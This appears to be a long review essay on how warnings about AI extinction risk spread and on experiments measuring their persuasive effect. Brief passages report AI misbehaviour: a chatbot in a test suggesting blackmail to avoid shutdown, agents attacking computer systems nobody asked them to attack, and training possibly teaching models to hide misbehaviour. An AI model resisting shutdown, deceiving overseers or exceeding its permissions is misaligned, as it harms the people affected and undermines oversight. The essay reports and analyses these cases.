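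Most of the content soon disappeared. In a typical chain, the first participant mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen remained after the next step and three reached the end, all distorted. Messages from different chains also became less alike. On average, 53 percent of the content of one chain's message was missing from another's at the first step, and 87 percent was missing by the tenth.

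The alarm lasted longer than the details. Participants dropped favourable statements about triclosan faster than unfavourable ones, and those who thought it riskier tended to do this more. Listeners then moved towards the tone of what they had heard. Moussaïd and colleagues described this movement with a simple equation:

α = α₀ + *s*(σ − α₀)

Here α₀ is the listener's original rating of the risk, from 0 to 1, α is her new rating, and σ is the share of negative statements among those in the message that take a side. The number *s*, which the researchers estimated at 0.45, measures how easily she is influenced. A listener who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80 percent negative moves to 0.4 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.58. She then retells the message in line with her new opinion, and her version influences the next listener.

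In computer simulations, this loop pushed groups towards extremes, and the direction depended mostly on what people believed at the start. The real participants already leaned towards seeing triclosan as risky. In the model, a group that began unworried would turn the same articles into reassurance. If this applies to AI, people who find talk of extinction silly should drop the warning when they retell a message as readily as activists drop the caveats.

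Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether messages about dreaded subjects change more as they pass from person to person. The 154 participants passed written messages along seven chains about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. The first person in each chain read articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Across the nuclear chains, 74 percent of the statements that took a side were negative, compared with 65 percent in the food-additive chains. Negativity rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food-additive chains. However, the difference between the two trends was not significant, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that dread makes messages turn negative faster.

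At the sixth position, Jagiello and Hills split each chain in two and gave one branch the original articles again. In the next message, participants in that branch distorted 20 percent of the statements they passed on, compared with 61 percent in the other branch. But in the nuclear chains, the articles did not detectably reduce the share of negative statements. With only seven chains, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that a campaign or a newspaper can correct the facts in circulation without changing the tone.

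Both experiments began with long, balanced texts, which participants had to put into their own words. On social media, thousands of people can forward a slogan unchanged with one click, so most of the information is lost earlier, when someone first reduces the argument to a phrase.

### Five phrases and the arguments behind them

**The paperclip maximiser.** In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose main goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. The example condenses the usual argument for loss of control into one image, and illustrates the claim that great intelligence does not bring sensible goals with it. Frank Lantz's 2017 browser game *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is the AI, brought the image to people who had never read the paper.

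The phrase kept the contrast between a powerful mind and a trivial goal, but dropped the explanation of how the machine came to have that goal. Many people assume that someone at a factory gave it a careless order. But the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used the same image in the early 2000s, has since said he meant that developers train a system for one purpose and it ends up pursuing another that nobody chose. A better-worded order would solve the first problem but not the second.

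**The 2023 extinction statement.** On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." More than 350 researchers and executives had signed it at publication, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei).

The signatories had different reasons for worry, so the sentence did not rest on a single argument. A longer paper from the Center the following month covered malicious use, competitive races, accidents in organisations and AI systems that escape control. The statement described the danger as severe and placed it beside two familiar ones. It gave no cause, probability, date or remedy, so people who disagreed about all four could sign it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, though they had not signed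 the Future of Life Institute's letter two months earlier, which asked for a specific pause.

The sentence was also short enough to quote in full. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament that September, and pollsters have since asked the public about versions of it.

Members of rationalist web forums were using the term **"p(doom)"** by about 2009. By late 2023 it had appeared in the New York Times, and Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had told an interviewer that hers was 15 percent. A careful estimate depends on whether developers will build superhuman AI, whether it will have dangerous goals and whether anyone could stop it. A p(doom) figure gives only the final probability, without those separate judgements, a time limit or any indication of which outcomes count as "doom".

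Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a New York Times bestseller. They argue that companies train AI systems but don't design what those systems want. In their view, a system much more intelligent than people would probably want something incompatible with human survival, and it would win any conflict. They say governments should agree to stop the development of such systems everywhere because humanity would get no second attempt.

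The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states the book's conclusion and hints at its remedy, but leaves out two conditions. In the book, "it" means artificial superintelligence, and the prediction concerns systems built with anything like today's methods and understanding. A reader who thinks "it" means AI in general can reply that companies have already built it and everyone is still here. "Everyone dies" is also disputed among people who take the danger seriously. Some expect that an AI that seized power would probably leave some people alive, perhaps because it cared about them slightly. They may still want to prevent the takeover.

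**"Pace the frontier"** reached a wide audience on 12 September through Amodei's (2026) essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The "frontier" is the most capable AI at any given time. Amodei was not the first to use the phrase, since his essay links it to a website of that name. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, which he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident.

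Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips, to keep it from overtaking the United States during a slowdown.

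The phrase kept the idea that someone should control the speed, but it doesn't say who, how much to slow down, or who would check. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was ahead in the race he wanted to slow. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither response endorsed the whole plan.

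Governments reacted less warmly. According to Alberto's newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused to slow down, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei later published a second essay on pacing. Zvi's blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* begins by asking what it means to pace the frontier, which suggests that the phrase spread before people agreed on its meaning.

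Some press reports also garbled one of Amodei's reasons, an attack in which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was a target. Outlook India described the attack as the misbehaviour of an agent in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, and The Indian Express called it an experiment. The mistake may have arisen because Amodei's short label puts the two names side by side with no indication of who attacked whom.

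### Signatories, resigning insiders and paid creators

The 2023 statement has little of the wording that made film lines memorable. People are unlikely to repeat a phrase like "societal-scale risks" in conversation. The signatures of well-known researchers probably helped it spread more than its wording did. But signatures can arouse suspicion when the signatories sell AI. Alberto notes that some readers dismissed Amodei's essay as marketing before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public.

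An employee who warns about AI after resigning is harder to accuse of promoting the company. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of ...". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. Coxon cited this as evidence that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

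Mint gives Coxon's announcement more than 125 million views. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as for the 2024 resignation of Jan Leike, who had helped to lead a safety team at OpenAI. That implies about six million views for Leike's. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can produce several. The two resignations also came more than two years apart, so the ratio can't show that Coxon's wording was better.

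In the same thread as the sentence about death, Coxon described the competition between the companies, said he was optimistic about coordination, suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary, and appealed to other researchers to speak up. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that "the extinction line is the one that traveled", and put that line in its own headline, with "by 2030" as the date.

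Further down, the same article qualified this by reporting that Coxon had told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, his former colleague Evan Hubinger similarly said that the risk from present models is low, but put the chance that AI kills everyone "within the next decade" at more than 10 percent. paddo's summary changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which brings the deadline forward by about six years.

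Other messages spread because organisations pay for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, California, for about a dozen experienced online video makers who had previously covered subjects such as climate change and romance novels. During the programme, 60 percent of their output had to concern AI's effects on society, which could mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects, and its application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

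Paying established creators can greatly increase an organisation's reach. ControlAI, a British group that campaigns on extinction risk, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a popular science programme, drew 1.8 million. These were largely the creators' existing audiences, so the comparison is better evidence of the effect of distribution than of the message.

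Wording may matter too. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the Berkeley audience about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested using blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. Nobody showed the two titles to comparable audiences at the same time, so other causes are possible. The new title was also further from what happened in the experiment, a simulation in which nobody died.

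### The objection from compression

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who has written extensively on AI risk, worries that the message that AI could soon be extremely powerful can spread without the warning that building it carelessly would be dangerous. Someone trying to persuade a friend of both points starts with AI's power, because the friend won't care about the danger without accepting that first. But the point about power is also easier to understand, so the friend may accept it, miss the warning, and decide that his own country or company had better build powerful AI before anyone else does. Karnofsky says he has seen this happen several times, but gives no examples.

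The diffusion chains support the general worry that details disappear, but they fit less well with Karnofsky's prediction about which part is lost, because statements about harm outlasted statements about benefit. In Moussaïd and colleagues' model, the result depends on the audience. Among investors or officials who are already excited about AI, the idea that AI is powerful could survive retelling while the idea that it is dangerous is lost. Most of the five phrases contain a word that conveys the danger, such as "extinction", "doom" or "dies". "Pace the frontier" has no such word, and a listener could hear it as advice on managing a product.

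Karnofsky's second concern applies to all five. A person who learns that AI is dangerous, but not why, may relax too early. If AI systems visibly misbehave less often after better training, she may conclude that researchers have solved the problem. But the training could instead have taught the systems to hide their misbehaviour until nobody can stop them. To judge the improvement properly, she would need to know that deception is part of the argument. Karnofsky therefore wants people to understand the case well enough to defend it in a detailed discussion.

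After someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs was among those in the industry who blamed inflammatory talk from "doomers", according to the Philadelphia Inquirer. A blog account in the suspect's name had mentioned Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Even if the account was his, the mention shows that he knew of the book, not that it led to the attack. The book proposes an international agreement between governments.

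The main reply to Karnofsky is that people can't learn from an argument they never hear. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, says there is a "massive awareness gap" between the public and specialists. Very few people will start with a long paper, but a blunt sentence may lead some to ask for more. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research group, says technical vocabulary means nothing to the strangers he meets in bars and airports. When he tells them "I think we might all die", they ask him to explain.

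This works well in conversation because Ladish can answer questions. People reading a headline have no one to ask, and view counts don't show how many of them went on to read or watch an explanation. Hank Green, who presented the SciShow episode, took ControlAI's money and discussed the subject with one of the book's authors, but still leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. He had evidently heard the argument, and may have understood it and disagreed.

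Some of the qualifications in a full explanation are also short enough to fit in a slogan. "AI could kill us all" suggests that today's chatbots might do it. "AI smarter than us could kill us all" is three words longer and excludes most of them. Both phrases leave out how a machine would come to have dangerous goals, which is much harder to explain in a few words.

### What the successful phrases cannot show

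These five phrases are on record because they spread. For each, there were probably hundreds of posts, titles and slogans that nobody repeated, and few people keep lists of those. "Notkilleveryoneism", a name that some people concerned about extinction use for their cause, is one of the few visible cases. It is as unusual as "p(doom)", yet hardly anyone outside their circles says it. Someone who studied only successful phrases could conclude that odd words help a phrase spread, because they would not have counted the odd words that failed.

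Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing every memorable line with a forgotten one. Researchers could similarly compare sentences about AI that the same person published on the same day. Coxon's thread would be a start, although readers see the first post in a thread more often than the seventh.

Quiet messages may also be missing because less sensational stories attract less attention and advertising money, as Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) suggest in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. In 2020 they interviewed 25 scholars, many of whom felt that stories of threat or miraculous solutions crowded out everyday accounts of AI. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers collected opinions and did not count stories.

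Events also drive coverage. The 2023 statement appeared six months after ChatGPT's release, in the same month Hinton announced his departure from Google and began warning about AI. Coxon resigned in the summer of the Hugging Face attack, and Alberto thinks Coxon's posts and the recent hacks together prepared the audience for Amodei's essay four days later. Amodei wrote that slowing AI development had made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because the systems then were too weak to learn much from. He made a similar proposal three years later, just after the public had read about AI agents breaking into a company's computers.

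## Experiments on what a catastrophic AI message does to its readers

To learn whether warnings about catastrophic AI risk convince people, which view counts can't show, researchers show people an article, video or talk and ask what they think. In most of these studies, people report more worry immediately afterwards. Several of the studies had no comparison group, so it is harder to tell how much of the change the warning caused. Many were also small, and some were run by people who want the public to worry more about AI.

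### Asking the same people before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to inform the public about threats to human survival, ran an early study in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. According to the Observatory's *Paper Summary*, its researcher Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and ran ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants read an article or watched a video from existing news coverage, such as a 500-word Vox explainer or a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race.

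Before and after reading articles or watching videos about AI risk, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause extinction. For 40 percent, AI moved up the list or appeared for the first time, and this figure ranged from 26 to 64 percent depending on the article or video. The Observatory calls this increased awareness, but the question partly tests memory, because participants had just read or watched something about AI causing extinction. It is perhaps more surprising that 60 percent did not move AI up their lists.

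A follow-up in April 2023, described in the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets had more effect, since items from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted, raised concern less. But two articles in Time had very different effects on participants' estimates of the probability of extinction. One by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the estimates by 11 percentage points, the most of any item, and the other by about four, among the least. With only 50 people for each item, chance could explain many of these differences.

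### Why the second answer is often higher

When a study has no control group, the change between the two answers has at least three parts:

observed change = effect of the text + effect of answering twice + effect of guessing what the researchers want

The last part is a demand effect. A participant who gives an estimate, reads an alarming article and then answers the same question again can easily guess the purpose of the study. She may raise her estimate to be helpful, or to avoid seeming to have ignored the article. The second part arises because many people have never thought about AI and extinction until a survey asks them about it. They start thinking when they see the first question, and might give a different answer ten minutes later whatever they read in between. Some people instead repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide a real effect. But when a text presents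 only one side, guessing the study's purpose and wanting to be polite both push answers toward that side.

A control group that answers twice but reads about something else shows how much estimates rise without the message. If readers of an AI warning raised their estimates by seven points and readers of a gardening article raised theirs by three, the warning would account for about four. The Observatory's studies had no such group, so the rise from 13.5 to 20.3 percent is better treated as an upper estimate of the effect of the articles and videos.

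How a study scores answers can add to the problem. The 40 percent figure counts only people who moved AI up. If 20 people in 100 changed their lists for no particular reason, and half of them moved AI up, the study would report increased awareness in 10 percent even if the article had no effect.

A pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, is especially open to demand effects. He gave 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family, one of four short texts about AI risk. He then asked how the reading had changed their concern and their support for federal regulation. About 80 percent said each had increased. The question implies that the reading was supposed to change something, and people can answer it accurately only if they can observe the change in themselves.

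Wilson also reports a "medium" effect size for concern, but the statistic he uses, Cohen's *f*, measures how much the results for the four texts differed from one another, not the effect of reading any one of them. A story about gradually losing control of AI had the highest average and an explanation of why AI might seek power had the lowest, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the ranking is at most a hint to test in a larger study.

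### Fear, hope and support for regulation

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read an article saying that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version focused on the danger, another stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was the control group.

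The frightening article raised the perceived risk of extinction most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Nine percent of people who read the frightening article called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group. The share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment supports the conclusion that a hopeful article raised support for regulation about as much as a frightening one while causing less alarm. An automatically generated summary under Roniger's post overstates the result by saying that the hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation".

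Of the articles, the frightening one increased support the most for a more drastic measure, a six-month pause on some AI development. Both the frightening and the hopeful articles slightly increased people's stated intention to read or talk about the risk in the following six months.

Roniger tried to explain these patterns by asking readers what they had felt. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, even though average support was higher among readers of the hopeful article. She attributes that article's success at least partly to its readers finding it more credible and expecting regulation to work better. The second factor fits the role of response efficacy in fear appeal theory. But she randomly assigned only the articles, so the link between fear and support may reflect existing attitudes, such as distrust of AI companies, that increased both. The hopeful article also gave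 readers information about remedies, so it differed from the frightening one in content as well as tone.

Roniger warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and she used only one article for each tone. Her comparisons between articles are less exposed to demand effects than the Observatory's results, because all three groups read a warning about the same danger and could make similar guesses about its purpose.

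A larger preregistered experiment in May 2024 compared good news about AI with bad news. American researchers gave one group a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education. A second group read a matching article on the harm AI could do in the same areas, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The final groups had 829, 877 and 1,330 people, respectively. The table shows how much each article changed the average answer compared with the control group, on scales from 1 to 7.

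| Outcome | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no clear reduction | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand possible problems before releasing more AI | no clear change | +0.31 |
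| Trust that science solves problems | no clear change | −0.22 |

The article on risks moved beliefs two to three times as far as the article on benefits. It also affected support for regulation, but only about a quarter as much as it affected beliefs about AI's impact. The article on benefits did not clearly reduce support for regulation, so people may want rules for a technology they expect to be useful. Roniger noticed the opposite pattern among Republicans, who saw more risk from AI than other Americans but supported regulating it less.

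The article on risks dealt mostly with errors, surveillance and the loss of human contact, so it is weak evidence about extinction messages. It also listed several risks together, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't say which one had the effect. They removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article from the survey, but applied no equivalent test to the control group. If impatient people hold different views about AI, the groups were no longer fully comparable.

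An earlier experiment suggests that much shorter warnings do little. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues showed some participants a sentence about the dangers of AI, including that it "could spell the end of humanity". In that group, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of people who saw no such sentence.

### When the readers are experts

AI researchers might be harder to persuade than the public, because they can argue with a text as they read it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 graduate students, academics, engineers and safety researchers and randomly assigned each to read one of four passages. In the first, Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, described the danger of AI with the wrong goals. In the second, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned about several technologies. In the third, Leopold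 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, presented a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, from the magazine WIRED, covered a way to block misuse of AI and mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman AI.

Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Concern rose slightly, but no passage had a statistically significant effect. The warnings did not clearly raise concern more than the WIRED article did, so the slight rise can't be confidently attributed to them.

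Field interprets the result as resistance from people with settled world views, and some experts did argue back. One complained that their passage's predictions "extrapolate naively" from past data. But only 87 people reached the second set of ratings, or about 22 per passage if they were evenly spread, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

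A third of the experts had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. Those who knew the safety literature better tended to worry more, but this doesn't show that reading it would worry the others, since people who are already concerned have more reason to read it.

### Audiences in 2026

The oldest of these results date from when the public had hardly heard of the danger. The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans several times, before they read anything, to name the three most likely causes of extinction. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 7 percent mentioned AI in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in 2026, after a summer of news about AI agents out of control. The Observatory calls its method rough and puts little weight on the exact percentage. A reader of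 its first study also warned that Prolific's participants are more liberal and more educated than the country as a whole.

Even so, an article that was news to most readers in 2022 would be news to far fewer today. Its effect could be smaller for that reason, or larger because recent events make the claim more believable. We can't tell which from the old figures, so they are best treated as evidence of the effect at the time.

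*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied an audience that was already worried. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if nobody outside the AI companies did much to restrain those companies.

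The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of participants did not change their answer. The median rose from about 50 to 70 percent, but this exaggerates the shift, because participants chose between broad ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already at 93 percent and could hardly increase, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent.

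Of the 15 people who said they had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This suggests that warnings change newcomers' estimates most. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people who had just learned a lot might have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have beforehand. They acknowledge that the audience selected itself and may have felt social pressure to report more worry. There was no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper.

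*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested texts about AI catastrophe on people who had not chosen to read about the subject. Between January and May 2026, 100 Americans on Prolific read excerpts from three articles about AI catastrophes and other large-scale harms, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the 97 who passed a reading test saw AI's effect on society less favourably and were less confident that testing could make AI safe.

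The result for loss of control was inconclusive, which is surprising after such a text, but the questions may be partly responsible. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control and testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. The change in wording could therefore have created an apparent shift or hidden a real one. The questions about AI's effect on society and about AI replacing human workers stayed the same. There was overwhelming evidence of a change in answers about the effect on society, while the answers about workers, taken together, pointed to little or no change. These readers had no control group either, although other participants in the same study read neutral explanations of AI and could have served as one.

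The other 718 participants took part in the study's main experiment. Some read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Other texts described recommendation systems in the same two ways. The human-like wording made little or no difference on nearly every question. So in a single sitting, a writer's claims about AI probably matter more than whether the verbs make it sound like a person.

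Campaigners also use quicker methods, such as focus groups in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on groups of this kind held in July and August. The consultancy says one storyline in favour of safety rules that moved from present problems to future catastrophe worked with men and women on both sides of politics. The dials measure approval only while people are listening, so they don't show what people believe the next day.

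### How long the effect lasts

None of these studies surveyed participants again weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory's first summary cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect tends to persist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gives reason to expect less. It measured how much written conversations with an AI or a skilled human persuader changed people's attitudes, and followed up with 2,782 participants five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

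If the Observatory's 6.8-point rise faded as fast as the AI's effect did, about one point would remain. The comparison is rough, because the conversations were not about AI risk and each participant was persuaded only once. Someone who reads a warning about AI may see the subject in the news every week afterwards. That could sustain the worry, but it would also make it hard to trace the worry to the first article.

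### Counterarguments and understanding

Outside a study, people can also hear from someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Amsalem and Zoizner's review found that framing effects shrink when people see competing frames, so a campaign's effects would probably be smaller than those measured in experiments with one-sided AI articles. Roniger's mixed article does not test this, because its hopeful half offers remedies for the danger without disputing that the danger exists.

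At Harvard, Kestin raised objections to Soares's case. He asked, for example, whether language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Estimates still rose on average, but Soares could answer each objection on the spot, and the audience had come to hear him. A better test would randomly assign readers to see a warning alone, a rebuttal alone, both or neither. This would also show whether the order matters.

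The studies provide even less evidence about understanding. Hou and colleagues tested whether people had taken in the articles so that they could exclude careless participants, but they didn't test whether anyone could explain how a catastrophe might happen. After reading the catastrophic texts, people also described an ordinary chatbot conversation in more human terms, but they may have been either picturing a machine with a mind of its own or copying the style of what they had read. At Harvard, confidence rose along with the estimates. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity, but people can also become more confident in a mistaken picture of the danger. The Existential Risk Observatory counts anyone who writes "robots" in answer to its question about extinction as aware of the risk from AI.

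## Message tests that compare extinction with jobs, children, war and the environment

Two tests have compared extinction with other concerns about AI, and extinction came last in both. Jobs came first in the American test, and environmental harm came first in the British one. Such comparisons are useful to a campaigner who has room for only one message, because even if a warning about extinction worries people, a warning about jobs or children might do more.

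### Eighteen messages, four at a time

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. The messages were similar in length, with three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

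They used a polling method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most compelling and the least compelling. She did this 15 times, so she saw each message about three times. A simple way to score a message from such answers is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

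Each message in this test appeared roughly 3,500 times. If people picked a message as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 500 times, it would score 700 / 3,500 = 0.2. Every question produces one "most compelling" pick and one "least compelling" pick, so the scores average about zero across all the messages.

MaxDiff forces people to choose between messages, which is an advantage over asking them to rate each one separately, because many people call everything "very compelling". But its scores are relative, so the lowest-scoring message might still persuade many people, and the highest-scoring one might persuade few. Suppose a leaflet about jobs would get 12 readers in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 11. If everyone finds the jobs leaflet slightly more compelling, it will win every comparison between the two.

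The test also had no control group and didn't require participants to sign anything. Participants only predicted which message would move them. As in Wilson's pilot study, the results depend on how well people can predict their own reactions.

Jobs had the highest average score and existential risk the lowest. The three messages about children also scored very well, at similar levels. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People more often picked the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive.

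Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk did worst across all demographic groups, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality, while messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

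Each theme's score is an average of only three sentences, so one bad sentence can lower it a lot. The mental health average was low largely because of one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme scored about zero. The 1,063 participants made nearly 16,000 choices, so the ranking of these 18 sentences is probably fairly precise. It is much less certain that three different sentences about extinction would also have come last.

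Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the danger to politics, because many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. People can therefore find a message compelling and still see no reason to write to their representative about it.

### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail to mobilise people.

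The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and hold their existing beliefs more firmly. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people will notice a line such as "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it.

People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years, but a person who expects it to grow by the same amount each year as in the first will expect it to be only 11 times as large. Even well-educated people who know about this bias make the mistake. Trippenbach and colleagues think the bias makes scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, feel unrealistic.

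The remaining barrier is that nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people can't relate it to their own lives as easily as losing a job. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves.

The study did not test these barriers. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred them from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the barriers apply to AI. The ranking of messages shows at most that extinction did badly, and the barriers are guesses about why.

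Some of the study's own findings fit the guesses poorly. Focus-group participants who discussed children kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. Those stories held people's attention even though they are about death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. Defenders of the theory could say that another person's death is easier to think about than one's own, but that wouldn't explain the result for weapons of mass destruction, which threaten the reader too.

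Poor intuition for exponential growth may explain why people doubt a detailed scenario with a fast timetable. It is less likely to explain reactions to a single sentence, because reading one usually doesn't require extrapolation. The research on personal reference points is mostly about memory, so it doesn't directly show that people won't act on a danger they have never experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion even though a full nuclear war had never happened. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

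Another, simpler explanation doesn't require bias. Someone who thinks AI will probably take her job but almost certainly won't kill her has good reason to find the jobs message more compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which both experts and the public considered catastrophe from AI unlikely. To separate this explanation from bias, researchers could first ask people how likely they think extinction is, then randomly vary one feature of the message, such as whether it mentions the reader's death.

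The paper's other evidence is Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked around the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023 but stayed low overall. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more in August 2025, when newspapers reported Raine's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. However, this compares a statement with a news event. A death that journalists cover for weeks will prompt searches whatever campaigners say, and there was no comparable event in 2025 involving AI agents out of control. Trippenbach and colleagues call the search data illustrative and warn that search patterns are volatile.

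### The British experiment

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, tested the same question with a stronger design. Its March 2026 experiment was randomised and preregistered, with 3,467 British participants. The figures in circulation come second-hand from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur who wants campaigners to lead with harms closer to people's everyday lives.

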